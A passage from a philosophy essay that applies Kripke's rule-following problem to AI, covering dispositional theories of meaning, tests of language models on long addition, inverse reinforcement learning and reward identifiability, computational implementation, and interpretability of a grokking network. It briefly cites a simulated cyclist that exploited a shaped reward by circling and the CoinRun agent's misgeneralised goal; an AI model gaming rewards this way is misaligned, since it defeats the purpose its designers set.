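- A situation is *normal* if nothing inside or outside the speaker is interfering with the speaker's general cognitive functioning.
- A disposition is *general* if it shows itself in the overwhelming majority of situations of the relevant kind.
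- An answer is *stable* if the proportion of other answers approaches zero as the speaker makes more and more independent attempts.

On this account, Maya means addition if she is generally disposed to answer stably with the sum in normal situations. An occasional slip doesn't matter, because she would correct it if she checked her answer. Warren explains why alcohol interferes with Maya's thinking but oxygen does not by appealing to the circumstances in which human cognition evolved.

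Miller and Sultanescu object in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Maya's disposition is compatible with two possibilities. She may mean addition and be answering correctly, or she may mean some function like quaddition and be answering incorrectly, even when she is clear-headed. There are infinitely many such functions, and Miller and Sultanescu ask how a description that doesn't mention meaning could exclude them all.

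Warren could reply that if meaning addition *is* having this disposition, then nobody could have the disposition and mean something else. Miller and Sultanescu's second possibility would not be a real one, so their argument assumes too much if it is meant to show that the theory is incoherent. But the reply needs some reason to accept the identification, and Warren's conditions don't always give results that support it. Smith may forget to carry every time, even when she is sober and rested, and however often she checks. Her answer of 28 is then general and stable, and Warren's account implies that she means addition without carrying rather than addition.

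The problem is worse for a language model whose software always picks the most probable token. Stability can separate a person's slips from their settled answers because a person's answers to the same question vary. This kind of model always gives the same output for the same input, so its wrong answers are as stable as its correct ones, and stability can't separate them.

Berg has a further objection to the stability condition. Let "temporal quadding" mean giving the quaddition answer on every prime-numbered attempt (the second, third, fifth and so on) and the sum on the others. Suppose Maya always gives the sum. Her answers depart from temporal quadding only on the prime-numbered attempts, and primes become rarer, making up 25 of the first 100 numbers but fewer than 8% of the first million. The proportion of her answers that don't fit temporal quadding therefore approaches zero, as Warren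 requires. Warren could respond that Maya means the function her answers fit best, which would be addition. That would be a new condition, and he would have to explain why closeness of fit determines meaning when some of a speaker's answers may be mistakes.

### Why some dispositions and not others?

Maya is disposed to say one thing when she is sober and another when she is drunk, and both are real dispositions. In the "Privilege Argument", Guardo asks what entitles the dispositionalist to treat only the sober ones as fixing her meaning. This differs from the demand for a non-circular description of the conditions, because someone could describe sobriety in chemical terms and still have no reason to think it has anything to do with meaning.

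It would be circular to count only Maya's sober dispositions because she gets sums right when she is sober. What counts as right depends on what she means, and what she means was supposed to depend on which dispositions count. Berg concludes that dispositionalists rely on a standard of correctness that they haven't explained. He contrasts them with philosophers who hold that speakers are correct when they agree with their community. That view has problems, but it does provide a standard.

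Henry Jackman holds that all of a speaker's dispositions determine all of the speaker's meanings together, so he does not have to choose a favoured set of dispositions. Maya's willingness to correct a drunken answer the next morning would then count along with the drunken answer. This is more plausible than a theory that ties each word to a single disposition. But Jackman still needs a principle for deriving one meaning for "+" from all of her dispositions, including those to make mistakes.

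Anyone who uses a language model's dispositions to identify its rule has to decide which conditions to privilege. A model may answer a sum differently depending on whether the prompt asks it to show its working, and on whether the software picks the most likely token or samples at random. None of these settings is the normal condition in the way that being sober is for a person. A developer might favour the setting in which the model scores highest, but the score measures agreement with addition, so this choice would assume that the model's rule is addition.

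Guardo (2023), in *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein’s Challenge*, argues that even a complete set of answers would not be enough to fix a rule. He defines "grus" so that *x* grus *y* was the sum of *x* and *y* in the past but is always 5 now. Imagine that a community has already answered every possible addition problem with the sum. Its answers fit grus as well as addition. To exclude grus, Guardo argues, people's dispositions would have to include times. For example, Maya would need to be disposed now to answer "125" if asked for 68 + 57 on her fiftieth birthday. He doubts that our dispositions have this structure. If they do, some state of Maya's must refer to her fiftieth birthday, and the sceptic can ask what makes it refer to that day and not another.

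A dispositionalist might reply that an undated disposition is what we should expect from someone who means addition, since addition doesn't involve dates either. This is reasonable, but it adds to the dispositions a preference for functions that go on in the same way. A language model illustrates Guardo's point. With its weights fixed, it can't respond differently on a different day unless the date appears in its input. If the date appears, the model can have dated dispositions, but we then have to explain what makes that string of characters refer to a day.

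### The same sign again

Every version of dispositionalism so far assumes that Maya meets the same sign, "+", on different occasions and gives the same answer, "125". Lane thinks this assumes too much. No two utterances of "plus" sound exactly alike, and people write "+" in many ways. A rule determines which differences matter. For example, "1000" and "0010" contain the same digits but are different numerals. If Maya's dispositions count only because she recognises these signs as the same, she is already following a rule, and dispositionalists can't use her dispositions to explain how rule-following is possible.

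Lane imagines a Martian who classifies every answer Gertrude gives as an instance of the Martian numeral for zero. The Martian concludes that by "+" Gertrude means a function whose value is always zero. The Martian is right about her dispositions but groups her responses differently from how she does.

One reply is that signs could be grouped by their causes and effects instead, just as a vase is fragile whether or not it recognises one blow as similar to another. This reply seems to suit language models well, because a program called a tokeniser mechanically converts text into numbered tokens before the network processes it. Lane would reject the reply because a merely causal grouping leaves out the intention to follow a rule and the awareness of following it. He thinks these explain why Gertrude makes a mistake if she miscounts, whereas a fragile vase that fails to break has made no mistake.

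Reiland doubts that Lane's problem extends from words to mental content. When a mind applies the same mental symbol to two tables, it probably isn't following a rule about what counts as the same symbol. If so, the tokeniser may be enough for asking what a model represents, though not for showing that it follows a rule in Lane's demanding sense. Someone must still decide which outputs count as the same answer, and different decisions give different lists of dispositions.

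### Giving a model the rule

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (October 2026), Niyar Barman, Omar Naim and Nicholas Asher gave language models an explicit rule for addition. The rule is recursive, so the model has to apply it again to its own output. At each step, the model adds the last digits of the two numbers and any carry, puts the last digit of the sum at the front of the answer so far, removes the two digits it has used, and repeats. For 95 + 17, it adds 5 and 7, writes 2 and carries 1. It then adds 9, 1 and the carry, writes 1 and carries 1. No digits are left, so it puts the last carry in front and gets 112.

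The researchers tested the models on 100 pairs of numbers at each of seven lengths, from 5 to 35 digits. Longer numbers require more steps, but the steps are no harder. The models were asked to write down every intermediate state and then the sum, and the software always chose the most probable token. The researchers scored the sums and separately checked whether the written states matched a correct execution of the rule. They accepted sums in bold type or after the words "the sum is", but required partial answers to keep their leading zeros. They therefore had to make the decisions Lane describes about what counts as the same.

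Accuracy fell sharply as the sums got longer. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B got 90% of the five-digit sums right but only 39% of the 35-digit ones. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct went from 82% to 0%. The smaller models were below 5% by 25 digits.

Correct sums often did not come from following the supplied rule. Of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit answers, only 24 came with a correct execution of the rule. Even 24 may be too high. The researchers report in an appendix that a more lenient comparison of the written states "still yields no correct execution", which is hard to reconcile with that figure. Their other checks also point to a low number. Over 1,000 problems of up to 50 digits, Qwen3-32B gave 594 correct sums, and only 28 of them matched the value that its own last written state would produce. Asked for 55,900 + 40,560, it removed the digits correctly but wrote 0 at every step. Its final state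 would have given 100,000, yet it gave the correct answer, 96,460.

The models were openly available and had no calculator or other tools, and the researchers had switched off Qwen's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Barman, Naim and Asher acknowledge that tools or training on intermediate steps may extend the range. The results don't show how the strongest systems of 2026 would perform.

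They are, however, evidence about these models' dispositions. Under this prompt, Qwen3-32B is not disposed to give the sum of every pair of 35-digit numbers. Its dispositions differ under other prompts. It got 26% of the 35-digit problems right when the researchers asked for the sum alone, and 14% when they asked for ordinary step-by-step working. Guardo's question about privilege applies directly, because nothing in these three percentages indicates which prompt reveals the function that the model means by "+".

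In another experiment, the researchers trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, on sums with numbers of up to 20 digits. It answered 76.12% of new sums within that range correctly, but none with numbers of 21 or 22 digits. This looks like a real case of something close to quaddition, with the change at the edge of the training data. When they also gave the network information about each digit's column, accuracy was 72.85% at 21 and 22 digits and 34.20% at 23 and 24. The researchers expect a system that has learned the rule for addition to keep working on longer numbers, or at least to get worse gradually as memory and precision run out. They treat a sudden collapse as a sign that the system has learned something tied to its training range.

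That is a sensible way to weigh the evidence, but a collapse doesn't settle which rule the small model was following. It might have been following the rule for addition but making mistakes on long sums, as people do when they add in their heads. It might instead have been following a different rule perfectly, or no rule at all. All three descriptions fit the same answers. To choose between them, we need to know which answers are mistakes, and we can't learn that from the answers alone.

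Even consistently correct answers wouldn't settle whether a model follows the rule for addition. Suppose a model gave the right sum for every pair of numbers up to 1,000 digits and wrote out each step correctly. This would exclude every rival rule that differs from addition within that range, and we would have good reason to rely on the model. But the written steps are also outputs, and they would fit a deviant procedure that departs from addition at 1,001 digits. If the model couldn't process longer numbers, no further disposition would distinguish addition from that procedure.

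The prompt does provide one standard, because it states the rule in English. When Qwen3-32B writes a row of zeros, it fails to do what the user asked, whatever rule the model may have been following.

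## Can a record of choices fix a goal?

When a user asks a language model to add two numbers, the request supplies a standard for judging the model's answers. An agent like the one in CoinRun never received a request, so we have to infer its goal from what it does. The matching account is a crude version of this approach, which identifies an agent's goal with whatever the agent is disposed to bring about. A better idea is that an agent's goal is whatever would make its choices good ones. Economists call preferences inferred this way "revealed preferences". Machine-learning researchers have turned the inference into a mathematical problem and proved theorems about its limits.

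### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that maximises a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had two uses in mind: teaching a machine a skill from an expert's example, and finding out what reward a natural system is maximising. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they also thought that a reward function often describes behaviour much more concisely than a policy does. For example, a driving policy needs a response to every traffic situation, but the reward function may only need to include safety, speed and the destination.

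The environment consists of a set of states, the actions available in them, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward of 1 is worth γ if it comes one step later and γ² if it comes two steps later. The value *V*(*s*) of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives Ng and Russell's test for whether a policy is optimal when the reward depends only on the current state. The policy's action *a*₁ must satisfy, for every state *s* and every other action *a*,

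Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*₁) *V*(*s*′) ≥ Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′),

where the sums run over the possible next states *s*′. In other words, no other action leads, on average, to better states.

Because these are inequalities, many rewards can satisfy them. If every reward is zero, both sides are always zero and every policy satisfies the inequalities. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a similar case, a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. No route leads to cheese, so a mouse that wants cheese can't do better than one that wanders at random.

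Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They addressed it by choosing a reward that makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes the zero reward and often gives useful answers, but it's a poor guide to what makes a goal the agent's own, because an agent can want something even if other policies would have achieved it nearly as well.

### One goal described in two ways

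Some of the rewards that fit a policy differ less than they appear to. Ng had studied such rewards a year earlier because of a practical problem. Agents learn slowly when the only reward comes at the end of a task, so engineers add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. The added rewards can encourage unintended behaviour. In his lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

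Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of shaping that avoids this. Give each state a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and change the reward for a step from *s* to *s*′ as follows:

*R*′ = *R* + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

The potential works like height on a hill. The agent gains by climbing and loses by coming down, so going in circles gives it no net gain.

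Suppose three cells lie in a row. The agent can move left or right, and moving left in cell 1 leaves it there. Entering cell 3 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other move gives 0. Let γ = 0.9, and let the potentials of cells 1, 2 and 3 be 0, 5 and 0.

| Step | Original reward *R* | Shaped reward *R*′ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| 2 to 3 | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4 |
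| 2 to 1 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 |
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 |

The shaped reward leads to the same behaviour as the original, even though it appears to favour cell 2 and penalise cell 3. From cell 1, going straight to cell 3 is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the original reward and 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9 under the shaped one. From cell 2, moving right gives −4, while going back to cell 1 gives −5 immediately and at best 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 later, a total of −4.19. Moving right is better by 0.19, exactly as under the original reward.

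The same holds for every complete path. The first step adds γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀) to the total and the next adds γ²Φ(*s*₂) − γΦ(*s*₁), so the terms for *s*₁ cancel. After *n* steps, only the two ends are left:

*G*′ = *G* + γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀),

where *G* and *G*′ are the path's total discounted rewards. If the path finishes in cell 3, Φ(*s*ₙ) is 0. If it never finishes, γⁿ shrinks towards 0. Either way *G*′ = *G* − Φ(*s*₀), as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove for the general case. Shaping therefore changes the totals of all complete paths from the same start by the same amount, and the two rewards rank those paths in the same order.

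So there is a good case that *R* and *R*′ are one goal described in two ways, just as 20°C and 68°F are one temperature. Even watching the agent learn may not distinguish them. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with a shaped reward makes the same updates as a learner with the original reward, if the second learner's initial estimates include the potential. Under a broad class of policies, the two learners behave identically throughout training.

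The comparison with temperature isn't perfect, because the two rewards disagree about unfinished paths. Going from cell 1 to cell 2 and stopping there is worth 0 under *R* and 4.5 under *R*′, whereas going on to cell 3 is worth 0.9 under both. Starting in cell 2 is also better than starting in cell 1 under *R*, but much worse under *R*′. Letting the agent choose its starting cell wouldn't reveal which reward it had, because we could treat that choice as an extra first step and shape the reward for that step too. Whether *R* and *R*′ are the same goal depends on whether a goal includes a ranking of things the agent never has to choose between.

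Other rewards that fit the same policy are clearly different goals. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 2 for entering cell 3 and 0.1 for entering cell 2. Going straight to cell 3 is still best. But if we walled off cell 3, this agent would keep going in and out of cell 2, while an agent with the original reward would have nothing to gain anywhere.

### A goal and its opposite

The discussion so far has assumed an agent that always chooses as well as possible, which people and most trained networks don't do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer can see only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*). Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer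 knows this policy completely, so watching the agent for longer would add nothing.

Take the agent that always moves right through the three cells. At least four pairs of a reward and a planner fit it:

- It gets 1 for entering cell 3, and it chooses the path with the highest total reward.
- It gets −1 for entering cell 3, and it chooses the path with the *lowest* total reward.
- It gets 1 whenever it does what its policy dictates, and it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
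- It gets 0 for everything, and its planner produces the same policy whatever the reward.

On the reversed description, the agent wants to stay out of cell 3 but always chooses the worst action for doing so. We can redescribe any agent this way. If we reverse both the reward and the way the planner responds to rewards, the reversals cancel and the behaviour stays the same. Every reward function fits every policy, because we can always pair the reward with a planner that ignores it and produces that policy.

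Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof of this last claim trivial, and nobody would be tempted to describe a person in this way. The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Their main result is that simplicity doesn't help. They measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity, and argue as follows:

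1. Anyone who has a pair that fits the policy can recover the policy with a short program, by applying the planner to the reward. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy.
2. A short program can also turn the policy into a pair with a zero reward and a planner that ignores it. So this pair is about as simple as any pair that fits. The same goes for the pair that rewards the agent for following its policy.
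3. The reversed pair is the intended pair with two minus signs, so it is about as simple as the intended pair.
4. The intended pair contains information that isn't in the policy, such as how far each choice falls short of the best one. So it is probably more complex than the degenerate pairs.

The first three steps assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which short programs can do the conversions. Without this assumption, someone could invent a language that uses a single character for the intended pair and a very long string for every other pair. "Reasonable" has no agreed definition.

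The fourth step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence about people. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full description of a shopper's planner would have to include the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, between and within cultures, and sometimes change their minds. A short program is therefore unlikely to be able to work out a person's biases from a list of actions.

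This evidence doesn't carry over to every artificial agent. The shortest description of a chess program's moves may well be "search for the moves most likely to lead to checkmate", in which case the intended pair is as simple as any. But a planner that ignores its reward could run the same search, so the degenerate pairs are about as simple, and simplicity wouldn't single out the intended pair.

Even a small difference in length can make one pair much more probable than the other, but which pair is more probable depends on the language used to describe them. A common way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit. If reversing a pair adds ten bits, the intended pair is 1,024 times as probable as its reverse, which is a fair objection to treating the two as equally good. But we could just as easily write a language in which "choose the lowest"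 is the basic instruction and "choose the highest" requires the extra bits. The reversed pair would then have the advantage. The agent's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either language.

Armstrong and Mindermann also considered counting a program's running time and requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, but neither change rules out the unwanted pairs. They conclude that inferring a person's goals requires "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some of these assumptions.

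### What more data could settle

Watching an agent in more environments can rule out many rewards. Walling off cell 3 would reveal a preference for cell 2, much as moving the coin revealed the agent's goal in CoinRun. Armstrong and Mindermann report that observing optimal behaviour under every possible set of transition probabilities determines the reward except for an added constant and a positive scaling factor, which they regard as harmless. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch found that less variety can be enough for agents that seek reward but also randomise in a particular way. Observing them with two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant.

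The three-cell example shows why a second discount factor helps. If we keep the shaped rewards from the table but reduce γ to 0.5, finishing from cell 2 is still worth −4, but going back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever is worth about −3.67. An agent with these rewards would never finish, whereas one with the original reward would still go straight to cell 3. This test assumes that the agent has the same reward under both discount factors, which we can arrange in a simulation but can't take for granted in a network trained twice.

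How much we learn from a new environment depends on what the reward is attached to. Suppose the floor of cell 1 is so slippery that the agent can't leave. If the shaped reward gives 4.5 for *trying* to move right in cell 1, the agent will keep trying, which an agent with the original reward has no reason to do. But if it gives 4.5 only for actually *getting* from cell 1 to cell 2, trying brings no reward and we can't tell the two agents apart. When the reward depends on the actual move, shaping preserves the best behaviour in every environment with the same states and discount factor, so no change to the floor would help us tell them apart.

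Two rewards attached to outcomes can also lead to the same choices in one environment but give the same action different values in another. Suppose an action leads to room A or room B with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either room has the same average as a reward of 2 for room A alone, so both lead to the same choices. If the action always leads to room B in a new environment, it is worth 1 under the first reward and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues show that a wide range of data sources therefore can't guarantee that a learned reward will work in an environment with different transitions. However, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 result that a learned reward is guaranteed to transfer if the training environments' transition probabilities are varied enough (technically, linearly independent), even if the data don't identify the reward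 completely.

Knowing how an agent makes mistakes can help even more. A perfectly rational agent's choices show only which option it prefers. But suppose the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's value), so that it makes large mistakes less often than small ones. With β = 5, an agent in cell 2 moves right about 72% of the time if the reward in cell 3 is 1, and 99.99% of the time if it is 10. Under this model, an agent whose reward is always zero chooses every action with equal probability, so the zero reward no longer fits every policy. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* similarly argues that identifying a reward from behavior is not always hopeless, contrary to a common impression.

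These gains depend on knowing β. A reward of 10 with β = 0.5 also gives 72%. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a proposal to measure an agent's capabilities in controlled tests and then calculate how it would behave if it used them fully. This would reveal something about the planner only if the agent was trying to do well in the tests, which is already an assumption about its goal.

Skalse and colleagues worked out what several kinds of data would settle if we had unlimited amounts of each and knew how the agent or judge produced them:

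| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy | Any change to the reward that leaves the best actions the same |
| Policy with random mistakes and a known β | Shaping, and changes that preserve each action's average reward |
| A noisy judge's comparisons of complete paths | Shaping that gives all starting states the same potential, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| A noisy judge's comparisons of all paths, including unfinished ones | Only the rewards for impossible steps |

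Noise in the judge's choices helps here because a judge who chooses inconsistently between two paths reveals how close they are in value. Comparisons of unfinished paths would separate the two rewards in the three-cell example, since the judge could say whether stopping in cell 2 is better than going on. Combining different kinds of data can also help, though most kinds leave similar ambiguities if the environment stays the same. The remaining ambiguity is harmless for many practical purposes, since someone who only wants a good policy for the same environment can often use any of the rewards that fit the data.

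Recent work has mostly extended these results to new settings. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that shaping remains undetectable in much more general environments than those with a finite list of states, as do changes to the reward in situations that have zero probability of arising. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward that fits a policy π when the agent seeks both reward and randomness:

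*r*ₜ(*s*, *a*) = log πₜ(*a* | *s*) − γE[νₜ₊₁(*s*′)] + νₜ(*s*).

Here E is the average over possible next states, and ν can be any function that gives each state a value at each time, provided the final values are zero. Each choice of ν gives a different reward that produces the same behaviour. To choose among these rewards, the method favours those with a simple structure, such as being mostly zero. Simplicity may be a sensible guess for rewards that people design, but there's less reason to expect it of whatever a trained network is pursuing.

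In games, the other players' rewards also matter. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that observing one fixed pair of policies may not be enough to recover a player's exact reward. It therefore looks for a reward that preserves the players' strategic behaviour, but one fixed pair sometimes isn't enough for that either.

### Evidence or fact?

These theorems limit what behaviour can reveal about a system's goal, but they don't settle whether there is a goal to discover. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls the failure to identify a reward "a fact about the model" and not a quirk of any particular estimation method. If two rewards produce exactly the same behaviour, no method that relies on behaviour can distinguish them. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) describes the usual problem as inferring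 a reward from a policy "which has been computed from" that reward. This assumes that a correct answer exists, even if behaviour can't reveal it. Nobody has shown that a trained network computes its policy from a reward in this way.

The theorems have a stronger consequence for anyone who thinks that having a goal consists entirely in behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows all the facts about the system's behavior and dispositions. If those facts fit a goal and its opposite equally well, then on this view no further fact could settle which one the system has, and its goal would be indeterminate rather than just underdetermined by an ordinary observer's evidence.

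A defender of this theory could reply that a goal is a whole family of equivalent rewards. This works well for shaping, where the rewards all rank complete paths from a given start in the same order. It doesn't work for the reversed pair, because reaching cell 3 and avoiding it are opposite goals.

A better reply is to make the planner part of the theory. Perhaps having a goal is being disposed to do what would best achieve it. That excludes the reversed pair, but it brings back the error problem, because no agent could ever choose badly by its own standard. The zero reward and the reward for following the agent's own policy would also still fit the agent's choices. Allowing random mistakes would explain an occasional slip, but not a systematic error such as always forgetting to carry in arithmetic.

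The theory therefore needs a more realistic planner, and behaviour can't tell us which one to use. Behaviour-based theories could still be right, because we could accept a principle linking behaviour to goals if it explained a lot, as we did with the one for temperature. But fit with behaviour won't justify such a principle, and neither will simplicity as Armstrong and Mindermann measure it. Philosophers have proposed other grounds, such as charity towards the agent or the naturalness of some goals.

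Even a unique reward function might not meet the extensionality condition. Skalse and colleagues' results show that an agent's behaviour doesn't constrain the rewards for steps it can never reach. Two goals that differ only in those rewards are like addition and a version of quaddition that diverges at numbers nobody could ever add. The researcher also chooses the list of states over which rewards are defined. If that list doesn't distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level, no reward defined over it will either.

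Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which the way someone reaches a decision seems to help show their goal. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but he is betting as if his is even better, and she calls. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confidence, that he will probably win. Her call fits both goals. In practice we could watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that we might also be able to tell by looking at her decision procedure. If she wants the money, the procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. If she wants to flatter Bob, it estimates that chance from his behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. They point out that we can learn what Alice wants this way only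 if the part of the procedure labelled "chance of winning" actually represents her chance of winning.

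## Can the internal mechanism fix what behaviour leaves open?

Alice's call in the poker game fitted two goals, but the steps by which she reached it might have shown which one she had. A machine's internal steps might likewise show whether it computes addition or quaddition. An adding machine works column by column, and a quaddition machine would also need a part that checks whether either number has reached 57. If we open the machine and find no such part, it seems obvious that it adds.

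The proposal is that a system follows the rule for a function *f* if its parts carry out an algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, for working out *f*'s value. This account is reductive as long as we can explain, without mentioning meaning or correctness, what it is for parts to carry out an algorithm. It suits neural networks especially well, because researchers can read and change every weight. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithms trained networks use.

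### Machines that fell from the sky

Kripke discussed machines in a long footnote to his 1982 book and in lectures two years later. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reconstructs his argument from a transcript of one of the lectures. The argument is against functionalism, which compares mental states to the steps of a program rather than to the physical events that implement them. A mechanical adder carries a 1 by turning a gear and an electronic adder by sending a pulse, but functionally they do the same thing. Kripke asked what makes it true that either machine is carrying a 1.

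One difficulty is that real machines have limited storage. Kripke spent much of the lecture explaining why such machines can add but can't multiply. A machine adding two numbers digit by digit only has to remember the carry, however long the numbers are, but multiplying takes more storage as the numbers get longer, and eventually the machine runs out. So we can't explain what makes a machine multiply by saying that its program gives the product in every case, because no real machine's program does.

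Describing the machine instead as an imperfect copy of an ideal one with unlimited memory doesn't settle which function it computes. Every physical machine sometimes malfunctions and eventually breaks down, so its outputs also fit other functions. One is Burgess's "nultiplication", a relative of quaddition that gives the product for numbers below some enormous *N* and zero otherwise.

Kripke objects to the obvious response, that the machine multiplies if it *would* give the product whenever it wasn't malfunctioning. Burgess regards this objection as the most important point in the lecture. A machine malfunctions when it doesn't do what it is supposed to do, and physics doesn't describe what things are supposed to do. Malfunctioning *as an implementation of a particular program* might be a physical property. The machine with no part that checks for 57, for example, is in perfect order as an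 adder but has a part missing as a quaddition machine.

We hardly notice this with a pocket calculator, because we know what its designers intended. Kripke contrasts it with an object that fell from the sky. The brain is like that object, unless a god designed it and told us what it was for.

A trained network is only partly designed. Engineers designed the chips and the software, so if a stray particle flips a bit and a chip multiplies two numbers wrongly, the chip has malfunctioned by the engineers' standard. But nobody designed the weights. If every chip works perfectly and the network answers "5" to 68 + 57, the engineers' specification doesn't settle whether the network has made a mistake. The developers' purpose in training it might, but that standard comes from the network's history, not its mechanism.

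Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argued that the standard account of computing a function can escape Kripke's criticisms without circularity. The argument has some appeal because we can describe an intact gear or a normal voltage without knowing what a machine is for. No one has managed to describe Maya's ideal conditions so independently. We could then say the machine computes whatever its parts would produce if they stayed in that condition and more of them were available. Kripke could still ask why the intact gear counts as normal and the snapped one as interference, since both obey the laws of physics. *Does Kripke’s Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View* agrees with Kripke and warns that we may never know what computers are unless someone solves the problem.

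### Does a rock compute?

Kripke's argument allows that a machine can work correctly as an implementation of one program but not of another. Hilary Putnam and John Searle questioned even that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) traces their doubt to the "simple mapping account", on which a system performs a computation if we can pair its physical states with the computation's states so that both follow the same sequence.

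Such pairings are easy to find. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so if we feed its output back into it, it produces 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. A rock warming in the morning sun goes from temperature *T* to *T* + 1, *T* + 2 and *T* + 3. If we pair *T* and *T* + 2 with 0 and the other two temperatures with 1, the rock has produced 0101 too. Putnam and Searle argued that on this account every physical system implements every computation. *Does Every Physical System Compute?* gives the example of a piece of the Berlin Wall running Microsoft Word, and reports that virtually everyone who writes on the subject finds this result unacceptable because it makes claims about computation trivial. The result would also defeat the mechanistic proposal, because if the CoinRun network implements every algorithm, its internal mechanism can't make its goal "get the coin" rather than "go right".

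The usual remedy is to restrict the pairings. On counterfactual accounts, the system must also be one that *would* have moved to the right next state from any of its other states. The rock fails this test because at temperature *T* in the evening it might cool down. On causal accounts, each state must bring about the next, and the rock fails again because the sun warms it. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, concluded that Putnam's argument fails but shows the need for a proper account of implementation. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, explains one of Chalmers's reasons. A real implementation must mirror every transition the program allows, including those a given run never uses, but the rock goes through only a single run. Chalmers also requires the system to have separate physical parts corresponding to the separate components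 of the computation.

A few philosophers still defend claims like Putnam's. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker version, that over a finite period every open physical system implements the sequence of states that a program goes through. In *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, Schweizer accepts the simple mapping account and its consequence that observers ascribe computations to systems rather than discover them there. But an algorithm is much more than a sequence of states, because it also settles what would have happened with different inputs. It's hard to see why we should ignore this when it is what we want to know about a calculator or an agent.

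Researchers can test these causal conditions directly in neural networks by changing a number inside the network and checking whether the rest of the calculation changes as the supposed algorithm requires. This excludes the rock and many fanciful readings of a network, but more than one reading may remain.

### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a network small enough to give the proposal a good chance. Its task was addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with hours numbered from 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. They trained a one-layer transformer, a very small relative of today's language models, on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

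At first the network memorised the training pairs and did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the network did it. It treats each number as an angle and adds the angles:

1. It turns the inputs *a* and *b* into the sines and cosines of *w*ₖ*a* and *w*ₖ*b*, where *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number that sets how far round the circle each step goes.
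2. It combines them using the identity cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*w*ₖ*a*)cos(*w*ₖ*b*) − sin(*w*ₖ*a*)sin(*w*ₖ*b*), and a similar identity for the sine.
3. For each possible answer *c*, it calculates cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This equals 1, its highest value, when *c* is the correct answer.
4. It adds up the results for several values of *k* and favours the answer with the highest total.

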